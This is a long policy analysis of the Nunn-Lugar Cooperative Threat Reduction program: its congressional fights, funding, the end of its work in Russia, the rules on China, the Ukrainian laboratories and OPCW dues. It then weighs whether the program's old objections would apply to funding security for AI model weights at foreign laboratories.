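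The argument also fitted some of the program's work much better than the rest, because terrorists might steal a warhead or a canister of uranium but could hardly steal a missile submarine. Many supporters thought the program spent too much on missiles and too little on nuclear materials, which were more exposed to theft. Most of the extra money in 1996 went to the Energy Department, which was securing those materials.

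Congress also added money after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The Bush administration had planned to cut the Energy Department's program for protecting nuclear material to $138.8 million. Congress restored it to about $179 million and added $120 million in emergency money. The Pentagon's program got only what the administration had already requested. The administration later said it had expanded the program's focus to support the war on terrorism. But fear of terrorism did not prevent the funding freeze of 2002.

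### Surviving hostile votes

American presidents after 1993 consistently supported this work, but the House did not, although according to a retrospective by Russia Matters, support was consistent through changes of leadership in both countries. Hostile House majorities could pass restrictions, but they then had to get them past the program's sponsors and their allies in the Senate.

Many opponents were not trying to end the program. Gilman, who supported Solomon's amendment, told the House that few if any members doubted the value of helping to dismantle weapons and store warheads safely. Members like him could accept a narrower program. Each time Congress banned spending on housing, conversion or cleanup, it removed something opponents could attack and made the rest of the program easier to support.

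The House votes were still close. If ten members had switched sides in 1996, or five in 1997, the House would have passed the conditions on Russia that Solomon wanted. The program would then have depended on the Senate, which would probably have weakened the conditions in conference, as it had weakened Dornan's.

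## How funding for work in Russia ended and what opponents object to now

By 2007, when Congress stopped requiring presidents to certify Russia, the country was already much richer than when the program began. By 2012 Russia could pay for most of the work, and its officials no longer wanted Americans at their military sites. American funding for work in Russia ended between 2013 and 2015, partly by Moscow's choice and partly by Congress's. The program moved on to other countries, and opponents raised some of the old objections and several new ones.

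### Moscow lets the main agreement lapse

The Pentagon's work in Russia depended on a 1992 umbrella agreement that was due to expire in June 2013. In mid-2012 the Obama administration gave Moscow a draft extension that kept most of the original terms, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction* (2015). Russia had accepted those terms when it lacked the money and the political will to secure its weapons alone. By 2012 it had the money, and some observers thought it was more than willing to spend it. Russian officials also seemed unwilling to let American contractors into sensitive military sites, even if refusing meant losing the funding. In October 2012 they indicated they were prepared to let the agreement lapse.

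Opponents of linkage had long argued that Russia would give up the aid if the conditions became too burdensome. That is roughly what happened, although the United States had not made its terms stricter. Russia had always had to accept American access in exchange for the help, and by 2012 it no longer considered the help worth it.

The refusal also supports Schoenfeld's argument that a richer Russia would pay for the work itself. If so, American money in the program's last years there was probably replacing a good deal of Russian spending. But critics who had wanted Russia to pay could not easily check how well it was guarding its weapons, because the United States could see much less once the contractors and inspectors had left.

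Just before the agreement expired, the two governments signed a narrower replacement, a protocol to an agreement that European countries had used for a decade to fund nuclear security and cleanup projects in Russia. Russia's Ministry of Defense would not take part, so joint work on destroying missiles and on moving and guarding warheads ended. Work on chemical weapons also stopped, though the two sides kept discussing technical cooperation. The State Department announced that "Russia will now take full responsibility over this mission". Many of these projects were already nearly finished. The Energy Department expected to keep helping Russia's civilian nuclear agency, Rosatom, secure nuclear material.

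Krepon wrote in *Nunn-Lugar, R.I.P* that the program had been possible only while Moscow was a supplicant and Washington was generous to a battered rival. This explains Moscow's decision well, but applied to Congress it conflicts with what the program's supporters had insisted since 1991, that the money was for defense and not generosity. If they were right, a worse relationship with Russia was not by itself a reason to stop guarding its plutonium. Some members of Congress may always have thought of the program as a favor, whatever they said in debate. Others may have decided that theft was less likely now that Russia could pay its guards.

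### Crimea and the money for fiscal 2015

In March 2014 Russia annexed Crimea from Ukraine, one of the states that had given up its nuclear weapons with the program's help. The House responded with conditions much like Solomon's. Its defense bill for fiscal 2015 would have barred the Defense and Energy Departments from spending threat reduction money in Russia until their secretaries certified that Russian forces were no longer occupying parts of Ukraine and that Russia was complying fully with two arms control treaties, one on intermediate-range missiles and one on conventional forces in Europe. As in the 1990s, the final law left these conditions out.

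Reif (2015), in *Hill Withholds Funds for Work in Russia*, reported that in December 2014 Congress withheld the entire $92.3 million that the Energy Department had requested for securing nuclear material in Russia. Of this, $66.9 million was for a program to protect and account for nuclear material, and $25.4 million was for the Global Threat Reduction Initiative, which secured or removed material at civilian sites. However, about $100 million remained unspent from earlier bills, and a Senate staff member told Reif that this was enough to complete the year's activities and start new ones if the energy secretary approved.

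Congress evidently moved some of the money it withheld from Russia to work elsewhere, since the two programs received $597 million, only $41 million less than the administration had requested. For example, lawmakers added $32 million for equipment to detect nuclear smuggling at border crossings, airports and small seaports around Russia and in the Middle East. Such equipment does not require Moscow's permission, but it protects less well than a guarded storeroom because it helps only if a smuggler passes it.

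Hostility to Russia was only one reason for the lower total. The staff member said the administration's "inadequate" request of $638 million for the two programs had made it hard to win an increase, and 26 senators had complained that summer about several years of proposed cuts. A Senate subcommittee had approved about $825 million, but this time, unlike in the late 1990s, the final figures followed the House's.

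The report that accompanied the defense bill gave two reasons for ending the Pentagon's work: securing and destroying nuclear weapons and material was "now a Russian responsibility", and the United States should no longer fund this "without Russian cooperation". The first reason resembles Hunter's argument that Russia should pay for its own treaty cuts, and it would apply even to a friendly Russia. But making security Russia's responsibility does not protect Americans if Russia neglects it. The second reason is better, because the United States has little to gain from buying equipment for sites that nobody from the program can visit. It would no longer apply if Moscow let the Americans back in.

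Much of this argument became irrelevant in late 2014, when Russia told the United States that it would no longer accept help securing its weapons-grade uranium and plutonium. The table lists the two governments' decisions separately.

| Work | What Moscow did | What Congress did |
|---|---|---|
| Destroying missiles, and moving and guarding warheads | Let the umbrella agreement lapse in June 2013 | Barred Pentagon money after fiscal 2015 unless a law specifically allows it |
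| Destroying chemical weapons | Let the same agreement lapse | Applied the same ban |
| Securing weapons-grade uranium and plutonium | Refused further help in late 2014 | Withheld $92.3 million for fiscal 2015, then barred new contracts for fiscal 2016 with a waiver |
| Removing reactor fuel from other countries | Kept cooperating | Sent no money to Russia for this work |

Moscow ended most of the Pentagon's work in Russia before Congress banned it. Moscow and Congress made their decisions on nuclear material close together, but Moscow's had the greater effect because Congress had left enough money for the work to continue.

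The program's budget fell at the same time, from $581.5 million in fiscal 2014 to $365.1 million in fiscal 2015, according to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Fiscal Year 2016 Budget Estimates* (2015). Congress's ban cannot explain much of that fall, because the ban applied only to later years and most of the Pentagon's work in Russia had already stopped.

### A ban that needs no renewal

Title 50 of the U.S. Code bars the Pentagon's program from spending money for any year after fiscal 2015 on activities in Russia "unless such activities in Russia are specifically authorized by law". The ban has no end date, so the yearly defense acts, including the newest one for fiscal 2026, do not have to renew it. The text the government was publishing in April 2026 listed no amendments since December 2014.

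The same section still advises the secretary of defense to focus any work in Russia on supporting the two countries' arms control obligations or reducing the threat from weapons of mass destruction. Congress evidently wanted to keep the option of resuming work there, but it made this much harder than under the old conditions. Before 2007 a president could release the money by certifying Russia or, from 2002, by signing a waiver. Now both chambers have to pass a law first. Since 2015 the House has therefore been able to block work in Russia by not passing one, whereas in the 1990s it had to persuade the Senate to accept new restrictions.

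The fiscal 2016 defense act barred the Energy Department from using that year's nonproliferation money for contracts with Russia or assistance to it, but the energy secretary could waive the ban after explaining to Congress why a waiver was in the interest of national security. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the fiscal 2018 act set a stricter test for a waiver. It required the secretary, with the agreement of the secretaries of state and defense, to certify that a nuclear-related threat had arisen in Russia and that the United States must address it. Unlike the Pentagon's ban, both of these covered a single year and would lapse unless Congress passed them again.

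The conditions of 1991 made help depend on Russia's behavior, while the fiscal 2018 test required a danger serious enough to justify it. The newer test suits the purpose better, since a government that behaves badly may also have poorly guarded uranium. Its weakness is that American officials may not learn of a threat inside a country they can no longer visit, and even if they do, they would need Moscow's consent to act.

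### Reports on China

As work in Russia wound down, the program expanded elsewhere. In 2002 the House had objected to Lugar's proposal to let the Pentagon spend up to $50 million of the program's money outside the former Soviet Union, and a year later it agreed only to short-term projects. Congress dropped that limit in the fiscal 2008 defense act. By 2013 the Pentagon was funding about as much work outside the former Soviet Union as inside it.

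Most training and equipment in the wider effort went to countries without nuclear weapons. This weakened the fungibility argument considerably, because these countries had no arsenals to modernize with the money they saved. They might still spend it on other things, but few of these would threaten the United States as a new Russian missile did.

China was an exception. In December 2016 Congress returned to linkage by limiting the program's work there. The U.S. Code's *Limitation on availability of funds for Cooperative Threat Reduction activities* requires the secretary of defense to commit money for China in half-yearly installments and to send Congress a report at least 15 days before each one. The report must say whether China has taken real steps to arrest Li Fangwei, also known as Karl Lee, who was charged in federal court in New York in 2014, and to disrupt his business. It must also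 cover any Chinese exports that help other countries build ballistic missiles or other means of delivering nuclear weapons, and list the diplomatic protests the two governments have exchanged about these matters.

These demands have little to do with how well China guards its own nuclear material. But unlike the 1991 conditions, they do not cut off funding when China's answers are unfavorable. Congress learns whether China has arrested Li, the committees can object twice a year, and the work can continue in the meantime. The China rule gives Congress the kind of information Cornyn valued in certification, with much less risk of a freeze like the one in 2002.

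### The laboratories in Ukraine

By fiscal 2016, biological work made up nearly 60 percent of the program's budget request. This work had begun as an effort to dismantle the Soviet germ weapons complex, but it had since shifted to improving safety at laboratories that held dangerous pathogens and helping governments detect outbreaks, particularly in Southeast Asia and sub-Saharan Africa.

Ukraine joined this work in 2005 through an agreement between its health ministry and the Pentagon. In June 2022 the Pentagon said it had spent about $200 million in Ukraine since 2005 and had supported 46 laboratories, health facilities and diagnostic sites. The laboratories belonged to Ukraine, and the money paid for safer storage, equipment and training.

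In March 2022, soon after Russia invaded Ukraine, the Russian Defense Ministry alleged that the United States had been using these laboratories to develop biological weapons. In one version, it claimed that American scientists were studying how migratory birds might spread disease into Russia. The allegation spread further in the United States after a Senate hearing at which Senator Marco Rubio asked Victoria Nuland, a senior State Department official, whether Ukraine had chemical or biological weapons. She answered that Ukraine had "biological research facilities" and that Washington was worried about Russian troops seizing them. Some American commentators treated her answer as an admission that the allegation was true.

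Tulsi Gabbard, a former Democratic congresswoman who later became President Trump's director of national intelligence, had a different concern, that fighting could release pathogens from more than 25 US-funded laboratories. Senator Mitt Romney, a Republican, accused her of repeating Russian propaganda. But her concern had some basis even if the laboratories were not making weapons, because the World Health Organization had advised Ukraine to destroy high-threat pathogens in its laboratories to keep them from escaping.

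The United States had paid for work at Ukrainian laboratories, and some of them held dangerous pathogens. Both facts were public, and the pathogens were the reason for the program. No evidence of weapons ever appeared. Izumi Nakamitsu, the United Nations' disarmament chief, told the Security Council in March 2022 that the UN was not aware of any biological weapons program in Ukraine. Russia then took its case to a special meeting of the members of the Biological Weapons Convention, who did not agree on a finding. In November it asked the Security Council to set up an investigation. Only China voted with Russia, while the United States, Britain and France voted against and the other ten members abstained. The abstentions do not show that the accusation was false, but Russia had a strong motive to produce convincing evidence and two formal chances to do so.

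This objection was new. Hyde and Hoke had worried about what Russia would do with the money it saved, while critics of the laboratories thought the assistance itself was creating the danger. A milder version of the objection deserves an answer, because a better-equipped laboratory can do more with a pathogen, and training for defensive work can sometimes serve other purposes. A better lock clearly makes everyone safer if a country already keeps anthrax samples in an old freezer. The case for paying to expand a laboratory's research is less clear, and a count of 46 supported sites does not distinguish between these two kinds of support.

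The dispute did not close the biological program. In its budget book, *Justification for Security Cooperation Program and Activity Funding* (2026), the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, still lists biological threat reduction first among the wider program's lines of work. The book does not divide the wider program's money by country, so it gives no figure for Ukraine. It proposes a large cut to the whole program, but for a reason unrelated to the laboratories.

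### Burden sharing and the budget for fiscal 2027

The administration requested $221.3 million for the program for fiscal 2027, 22 percent less than the $282.8 million Congress provided for fiscal 2026. Even without adjusting for inflation, the request is smaller than what Congress provided in any year from fiscal 1992 through 2004.

| Fiscal year | Amount (millions of dollars) | Stage |
|---|---|---|
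| 2014 | 581.5 | Actual |
| 2015 | 365.1 | Enacted |
| 2016 | 358.5 | Requested |
| 2026 | 282.8 | Enacted |
| 2027 | 221.3 | Requested |

The budget book attributes the cut to the priorities of the 2026 National Defense Strategy and the aim of increasing "burden sharing with allies and partners". It uses nearly the same sentence for humanitarian aid and for the forces fighting the Islamic State. The explanation does not assess whether securing pathogens or nuclear material still works, though officials may have studied the program closely before cutting it.

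The call for burden sharing revives the demand Congress once made of Russia, a large state with its own reasons to guard its weapons, that recipients pay part of the cost. It is reasonable to ask this of a partner whose border troops are being funded, since those troops protect that partner first. The argument is weaker for a poor country with a collection of dangerous pathogens. Such a country may value better security far less than the United States does, and may leave the collection as it is rather than pay.

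A shortage of defense money does not explain the cut. The administration requested $1.54 trillion for national defense for fiscal 2027, including $350 billion that depended on separate legislation, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *FY 2027 Defense Budget Request Briefing Book Fact Sheet* (2026). Its request for nuclear weapons rose from $87 billion to $98 billion, an increase about 50 times the size of the whole request for Cooperative Threat Reduction. Opponents had called the program a raid on the defense budget in 1991, but by 2026 it was a tiny part of a rapidly growing budget.

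The Energy Department's nonproliferation work fared better. Congress provided $2.396 billion for it in fiscal 2025, and the administration requested $2.285 billion for fiscal 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development Appropriations for Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2025). Democrats on the House Appropriations Committee complained that the House's fiscal 2026 bill would have cut the account by 17 percent. The Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* reports that the administration requested $2.39 billion for the account for fiscal 2027, compared with $27.44 billion for nuclear warheads. The account covers much more than help to foreign governments and is broader than the Pentagon's program, which may be why it escaped a similar cut.

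Russia now appears in these budgets as a threat. The Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* lists Russia and China as states that are expanding and diversifying their nuclear arsenals. The State Department, which has its own office of Cooperative Threat Reduction, went further and began using threat reduction money against Russia, so opponents cannot call that spending aid to Moscow. Its notice *Addressing Development and Use of Chemical and Biological Weapons by Russia* (2025) offered to fund work with drug, chemical and biotechnology companies to keep Russia from buying their materials and equipment for weapons.

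The same office has changed how it defends its spending. The Bureau of International Security-Nonproliferation's *2026 CTR Non-Proliferation Programing* (2026) presents its work as part of the president's America First policy and as a way to keep the Chinese Communist Party from exploiting American technology, including AI. The bureau also promised to help American companies sell small nuclear reactors abroad, which it said would bring deals worth billions of dollars and thousands of American jobs. Supporters in the 1990s also stressed the benefits to American companies, though the defense conversion projects created very few American jobs. Such promises may appeal to an administration that dislikes foreign aid, but they could also steer money toward countries that want to buy reactors and away from countries with the worst security.

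Congress had not settled the matter by late summer. On June 15, the armed services committees reported the Senate and House versions of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. Senate, 2026; U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). In mid-August, Daniels (2026) noted in *Tracking FY 2027 Defense Appropriations, Reconciliation, and the Supplemental Request* that Congress had yet to enact any defense funding for the fiscal year beginning October 1. A late bill would not stop the program at once, because the Office of Management and Budget (2026) lists the fiscal 2026 money as available through fiscal 2028.

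In the fiscal 2027 request, the White House itself proposed a cut, whereas in the 1990s the House had tried to cut what the White House requested. Congress can still provide more than a president requests, but an administration that doubts the program can spend the money slowly, as the first Bush administration did.

### Unpaid dues to the chemical weapons inspectors

In the fall of 2026 the opposition extended to funding for the international agencies that check whether countries are keeping their commitments on weapons of mass destruction. Stricker (2026) wrote on October 20, in *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies*, that two leading agencies faced limits on American money, although the State Department had said that both directly advanced American security. The effects are clearest at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which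 carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention from The Hague.

The United States owed the OPCW $17 million for 2026, about a fifth of the agency's annual budget. In *Time To Fund the OPCW*, Erath (2026) published a letter in which Gregory Koblentz and 18 other experts urged Rubio, by then secretary of state and national security adviser, to pay. Erath suspected that the dispute stemmed from a general skepticism about international organizations. He did not think it was partisan, since the agency had long had support from both parties.

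If Erath is right, this objection has little in common with the older ones. The OPCW has no arsenal to modernize with the money it saves. The United States owes the payment as a member of the treaty and voted for the budget the year before, so the payment is not a favor to a foreign government. Hunter's 1996 complaint that Americans had never agreed to pay for Russia's cuts does not apply either, because they did agree to pay these dues. A skeptic could still argue that the agency is ineffective, citing Syria. *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, 2026) recounts how President Bashar al-Assad went on using chemical weapons there after the OPCW had verified the destruction of his declared stockpile.

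Syria also provides the best argument for paying. After Assad fell in December 2024, the new government let inspectors look for what he had hidden. In May 2026 the OPCW confirmed the discovery of dozens of his chemical weapons, and in August its inspectors began supervising their destruction. By late September Syria had destroyed just over half of them. Erath also argued that the agency had repeatedly kept terrorists from getting chemical weapons. That is much harder to check than the destruction of weapons in Syria, because nobody can count what was prevented, just as nobody could count the thefts that American locks had prevented in Russia.

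Deutsch (2026) reported in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* that by November 23 the agency was missing a quarter of its budget of about $91 million. If the United States still owed the full $17 million, its debt made up roughly three quarters of the gap. Sabrina Dallafior, the agency's new head, told her staff that operations would pause in December, and work to destroy the remaining weapons in Syria might also have to stop.

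## Whether the objections apply to paying for security at foreign AI laboratories

The Cooperative Threat Reduction program paid to guard weapons in other countries because a theft there could endanger Americans. A similar argument applies to guarding model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model, at foreign laboratories. No government appears to have proposed paying for security at a rival's AI laboratories, so Congress has never debated the idea, and applying the old objections to it takes a good deal of inference. But members of Congress would very likely raise those objections again, and some would be stronger this time.

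### Why a state might want a rival's laboratories to be secure

Anyone who copies a model's weights can run the model without paying to train it. The thief can also pass copies to others, and no government could be sure of recovering them all. Counting plutonium canisters will eventually reveal that one is missing, but copying a file leaves the original in place. If a criminal group stole a Chinese model that was good at breaking into computers, the group could use it against American hospitals as easily as against Chinese ones.

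*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends that companies guard their model weights better and that governments agree to stop high-risk models from spreading. It proposes a "red line" against publishing the weights of models with expert skill in virology, and cites the Biological Weapons Convention as a case where states saw a common interest in containing a technology. In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, American and Chinese participants in an unofficial dialogue also discuss whether their countries could coordinate against groups that misuse AI.

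Improving security at the least secure laboratory can reduce the overall risk of theft the most. Suppose an American and a Chinese laboratory hold equally dangerous models and, to use invented figures, thieves have a 5 percent chance of stealing the American model in a given year and a 30 percent chance of stealing the Chinese one. If the two risks are independent, the chance that at least one model is stolen is 33.5 percent. Halving the American risk lowers this to about 32 percent, while halving the Chinese risk lowers it to about 19 percent. If the American model is much more dangerous than the Chinese one, however, it may still be better to spend the money on the American laboratory first.

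The argument for paying for security fails when a model's owner publishes the weights, because nobody needs to steal them. The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate on Now* (2026) lists the Chinese models DeepSeek-v4 and Kimi-K2.5 and the American models gpt-oss and Gemma 4 among those that anyone can download. The nuclear program did not face this problem because Russia never gave away warheads. Security spending could protect only the models that a laboratory keeps private, including those it has not yet released. Before paying, a donor would want to know what the laboratory planned to publish.

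### Funding, shared tools and common standards

A state that wants a rival's laboratories to be safer can pay for the work, share designs or software, or help write a standard that laboratories everywhere meet at their own expense. Published proposals for working with rivals are mostly about sharing and standards.

A favorite precedent for helping a rival with security is the permissive action link, a device that prevents anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorization. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) recount in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that the United States shared basic designs for these links with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. Both governments wanted to avoid an accidental war, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. Because the United States gave only information,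 the help freed almost no Soviet money for other uses and needed no yearly appropriations like Nunn-Lugar's.

A 2025 paper from the research organization RAND, *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security*, applied this precedent to China, arguing that Washington might again want to make a competitor safer out of self-interest. It proposed no funding and said that even technical cooperation might be too risky. It preferred talks on subjects such as risk management and incident reporting. On timing, it noted that earlier contact between experts had helped the United States share the links with the Soviet Union, while a lack of contact had hindered similar efforts with China and Pakistan.

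Bucknall and colleagues came closest to a proposal on laboratory security, suggesting that rival countries could develop common standards for protecting model weights. The work might include cryptographic methods, specifications for the hardware that protects a model, and ways for an outsider to check a laboratory's security without seeing the weights. Each laboratory would keep its own defenses confidential, much as countries build their own secure systems using international cryptography standards. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) suggests this is possible because research on safety is separate enough from research on performance for states to coordinate on security without sharing advances in performance.

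Direct comparisons with Nunn-Lugar are harder to find. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) summarizes a 2024 study by Jeffrey Ding, who drew lessons for AI from American cooperation on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Ding looked at when states can share safety technology, which is a different question from whether a legislature will pay for it.

Most proposals to spend public effort or money on AI laboratory security are about American laboratories. The Institute for Progress has proposed a national program to reach "Security Level 5", the highest level on a security scale for AI systems, through better hardware, software, buildings and checks on staff. Covino and Delaney, in *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, also want the government to help American companies. They cite estimates that Chinese AI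 was only seven to ten months behind, and argue that keeping the American lead depends on preventing theft.

Other proposals would punish rivals or cooperate only with allies. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends that the United States deter theft by committing to responses such as sanctions. A paper from the Hoover Institution calls for an allied system to assess and defend against AI threats. Political opinion is even less favorable to helping China. An article in War on the Rocks sets out the national security case for punishing Chinese laboratories, which it accuses of exploiting billions of dollars' worth of American research and then giving away the results. A bill to pay for better security at those laboratories would be hard to pass.

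### What American law would allow

No American law seems to specifically cover payments for security at foreign AI laboratories, but several rules and proposals would affect them. The Pentagon's program can still spend money in China if it sends Congress reports twice a year. But the program exists to reduce the threat from weapons of mass destruction, so work on AI models would probably need new authority from Congress.

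Export controls would limit what a donor could send. Bucknall and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that the Commerce Department's control list included some encryption software, and that separate controls restricted China's access to the most advanced chips. A shipment of encryption tools or secure servers could therefore require a license, though advice on hiring guards might raise no problem.

#### The Wolf amendment

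Since 2011 Congress has restricted work with China by NASA and the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy. The restriction is known as the Wolf Amendment, after Frank Wolf, then a Republican congressman from Virginia. The fiscal 2026 version, in the Congressional Record (2026), bars both agencies from using money from that year's appropriations act to "participate, collaborate, or coordinate bilaterally in any way" with China or a Chinese-owned company unless a later law specifically allows it. President Trump signed the act on January 23, 2026, according to the National Academies' *2026 CJS Summary and Hidden Gems*. The ban covers only money from that act, so Congress has to renew it each year.

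The agencies can avoid the ban by certifying that an activity poses "no risk" of passing China information that matters to national or economic security, and that it will not knowingly involve officials whom the United States has linked directly to human rights abuses. They must consult the FBI first and tell Congress at least 30 days ahead who will take part, where and why. Unlike most of the 1991 conditions on Russia, this test concerns the activity rather than China's general conduct. "No risk" is still a very high standard. An official could perhaps certify a meeting about vocabulary, but it is hard to see how anyone could certify a project to install American security systems in a Chinese laboratory.

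The Wolf Amendment would not stop the Pentagon, the State Department or the Treasury from running such a project. It matters more as evidence of what Congress will tolerate. Payload's *A Debate on the Wolf Amendment* reports that experts have debated repealing it, but Congress has recently pressed for stricter enforcement. In May 2026 the House Select Committee on China's *Select Committee Releases Report on NASA's Research Security* (2026) announced that the committee had found hundreds of NASA-supported publications that might violate the rule. The Washington Examiner's *Stop letting China exploit NASA research* (2026) then urged Congress to strengthen it. If joint papers on space science cause this much suspicion, payments to AI laboratories would cause far more.

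#### Hawley's bill

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced a much broader ban in January 2025. His *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* would prohibit exports to China of any technology that could contribute to AI capabilities. It would also bar Americans from doing AI research with Chinese universities, companies or government bodies, or sending information about AI research to China. A company that broke the research rules could be fined up to $100 million and lose its federal contracts.

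The bill does not mention security assistance, but it would probably block most of it. Its definition of technology includes servers, storage and networks built for AI. Its research ban covers American companies and universities, so a federal agency that wanted to help would struggle to find a contractor. Read literally, the ban on sending research information could also cover American engineers who worked with Chinese counterparts on the standards that Bucknall and colleagues recommend.

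*Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China*, from Senator Hawley's office, described one aim as "halting the subsidization of CCP [Chinese Communist Party] innovation". MeriTalk (2025) quoted Hawley as saying that money and data flowing into Chinese AI would "ultimately be used against the United States". Solomon and Hyde had said much the same about aid to Russia. Hawley's objection is broader because he made no exception for spending that might also protect Americans.

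The bill has not advanced. It had one sponsor and no amendments, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2025), and it went to the Senate Judiciary Committee on the day Hawley introduced it. It will expire when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

#### The bills of December 2026 and the talks with China

The main AI bills before Congress would regulate AI developers, not assist foreign ones. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published in December 2026 by the AI policy publication Transformer, describes three major proposals: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None is law, but the SAFE AI Act could affect foreign assistance indirectly because it would put government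 evaluators inside AI companies. The US government would find it easier to ask for access to a Chinese laboratory if it already had evaluators in American ones.

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, but neither offered money in its announcements. In September 2026 they agreed to hold what the White House calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using President Trump's preferred name for AI, and to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes both governments' statements, which promise an exchange of views on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents.

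Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech on November 10 that the talks would cover how to assess advanced models before their release and how to keep humans in charge of them, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) added that the governments planned to exchange best practices for testing models. A week later, public statements still did not explain who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi also discussed AI in Shenzhen that month. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has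 a new front* (December 2026).

An exchange of best practices could one day include laboratory security. Paying for security at foreign laboratories would be a much bigger step, and Congress would have to provide the money.

### How the old objections would fare

The table gives rough judgments of each objection. Those in the last three columns are inferences, because nobody has tried such a program.

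| Objection | Russia in the 1990s | A rival's AI laboratory | An ally's | A poorer state's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The recipient can pay | Partly true | True | True | Often false |
| Help frees money for a threat | Likely for missile cuts, less so for chemical weapons | Possible, up to the size of the planned security budget | Little threat | Little money to free |
| Help protects something the recipient could use against the donor | True of stored warheads, false of destroyed missiles | True | Mostly harmless | Depends on who else uses the site |
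| Help reveals the donor's methods | A limited problem | A serious problem | A smaller problem | A problem if secrets leak onward |
| The donor cannot check the results | False of destroyed missiles, partly true of security work | Mostly true | Less true | Less true |

#### A recipient with money of its own

China's government cannot claim to be too poor to pay for security, as Russia's could in the early 1990s, and a company that can afford to train a leading model can afford to protect it. Schoenfeld's argument that a richer Russia would guard its own weapons applies even more strongly to an AI laboratory, which also has a commercial reason to protect a model that was very expensive to train.

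But a laboratory that can afford good security may still buy too little of it, because outsiders would suffer much of the harm from a theft. This is the best reason for someone else to pay. Suppose better security costs $100 million, saves the laboratory $30 million in expected losses, and saves everyone else $200 million. The laboratory will not buy it, although the total benefits are more than twice the cost.

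American taxpayers have less reason to pay for security at Chinese AI laboratories, because Beijing could order the laboratories to spend the money themselves. Chinese regulators already give AI developers orders about safety. RAND noted in early 2025 that all three of China's AI regulations required some kind of incident reporting. Persuading Beijing to require better security would cost far less than buying it and would not depend on yearly votes in Congress.

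Hunter's complaint that Americans were paying for what Russia had already promised would not apply to Chinese AI laboratories, because China has made no treaty promise to secure its models. A donor could ask for such a promise in return for its money.

The objection that the money is needed at home would do more damage here than it did to payments for weapons security. A member of Congress could point out that American laboratories need better security themselves, as IFP and Covino and Delaney argue. Supporters could answer with the calculation about the least secure laboratory, but few voters would find it as persuasive as a complaint about protecting Chinese companies first. American AI companies would also have a reason to oppose the payments, since the recipients compete with them for customers, whereas Russia's missile bases had no American competitors.

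#### Computing power in place of missiles

An AI laboratory could spend any money that the help freed on computing power, a basic ingredient of stronger models. As in Russia, the help could free no more than the recipient had planned to spend on the same work.

Suppose the United States gives a Chinese laboratory security equipment and services worth $40 million. The laboratory already has 50,000 AI chips, and each new one costs $40,000. All these figures are invented.

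| Security spending planned without help | Most that the help can free | Chips this could buy | Increase in computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $40 million | 1,000 | 2% |
| $5 million | $5 million | 125 | 0.25% |
| Nothing | Nothing | None | None |

A laboratory that takes security seriously would have paid for it anyway, so it can spend the money it saves on 1,000 chips, and the donor gets no extra security. A careless laboratory would have spent little on security, so the help frees up money for very few chips and nearly all of it improves security. The donor should therefore want to help careless laboratories, but this would reward their neglect. If other laboratories noticed, they might delay their own security spending in the hope of getting help too.

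Hawley's claim about money flowing into Chinese AI is right for the first row and mostly wrong for the other two. The example may also overstate the danger. If export controls keep a Chinese laboratory from buying the best chips, an extra $40 million will buy less computing power than the table suggests, though the laboratory could still spend the money on researchers, electricity or Chinese chips.

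Help in kind would limit the savings, as it did in Russia, if the laboratory could not use the equipment for anything else. A device that stores encryption keys is fairly safe to give, but the building, power supply and servers of a complete secure data center could also be used to train new models. Bucknall and colleagues warn that computing resources shared for safety research could also help a rival build harmful systems.

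#### Whether a lock removes a threat

A foreign laboratory can still use its model after the United States helps secure it, so the fair comparison is with the program's work on warhead storage rather than its destruction of missiles, silos and submarines, which removed weapons from use. The United States paid to protect warheads that Russia kept, and Congress accepted this because it feared a stolen warhead more than one in Russian hands.

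That reasoning applies to AI only if the donor fears thieves more than it fears the laboratory's own government, and many Americans would not. The nuclear balance was fairly stable in the 1990s, and better fences around warheads did not make them more powerful. In AI, the two countries are competing to build stronger systems, and help with security might make the rival more confident in using the systems it has.

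RAND described this danger by comparing AI safety measures to "seatbelts and brakes" that could let Chinese organizations "drive faster and more dangerously". American officials similarly feared that permissive action links would lead Pakistan to keep its nuclear weapons at higher readiness, raising the overall risk. RAND was writing about AI safety in general, but the worry extends to security, because a laboratory that trusts its defenses might take on secret military work that it would otherwise have refused.

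Good security can also slow a laboratory down, because staff have to work with fewer permissions, on isolated computers, and with more checks on what they copy. This slowdown might outweigh the effect of any extra confidence, and it is one reason a laboratory could turn down even free security help. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger.

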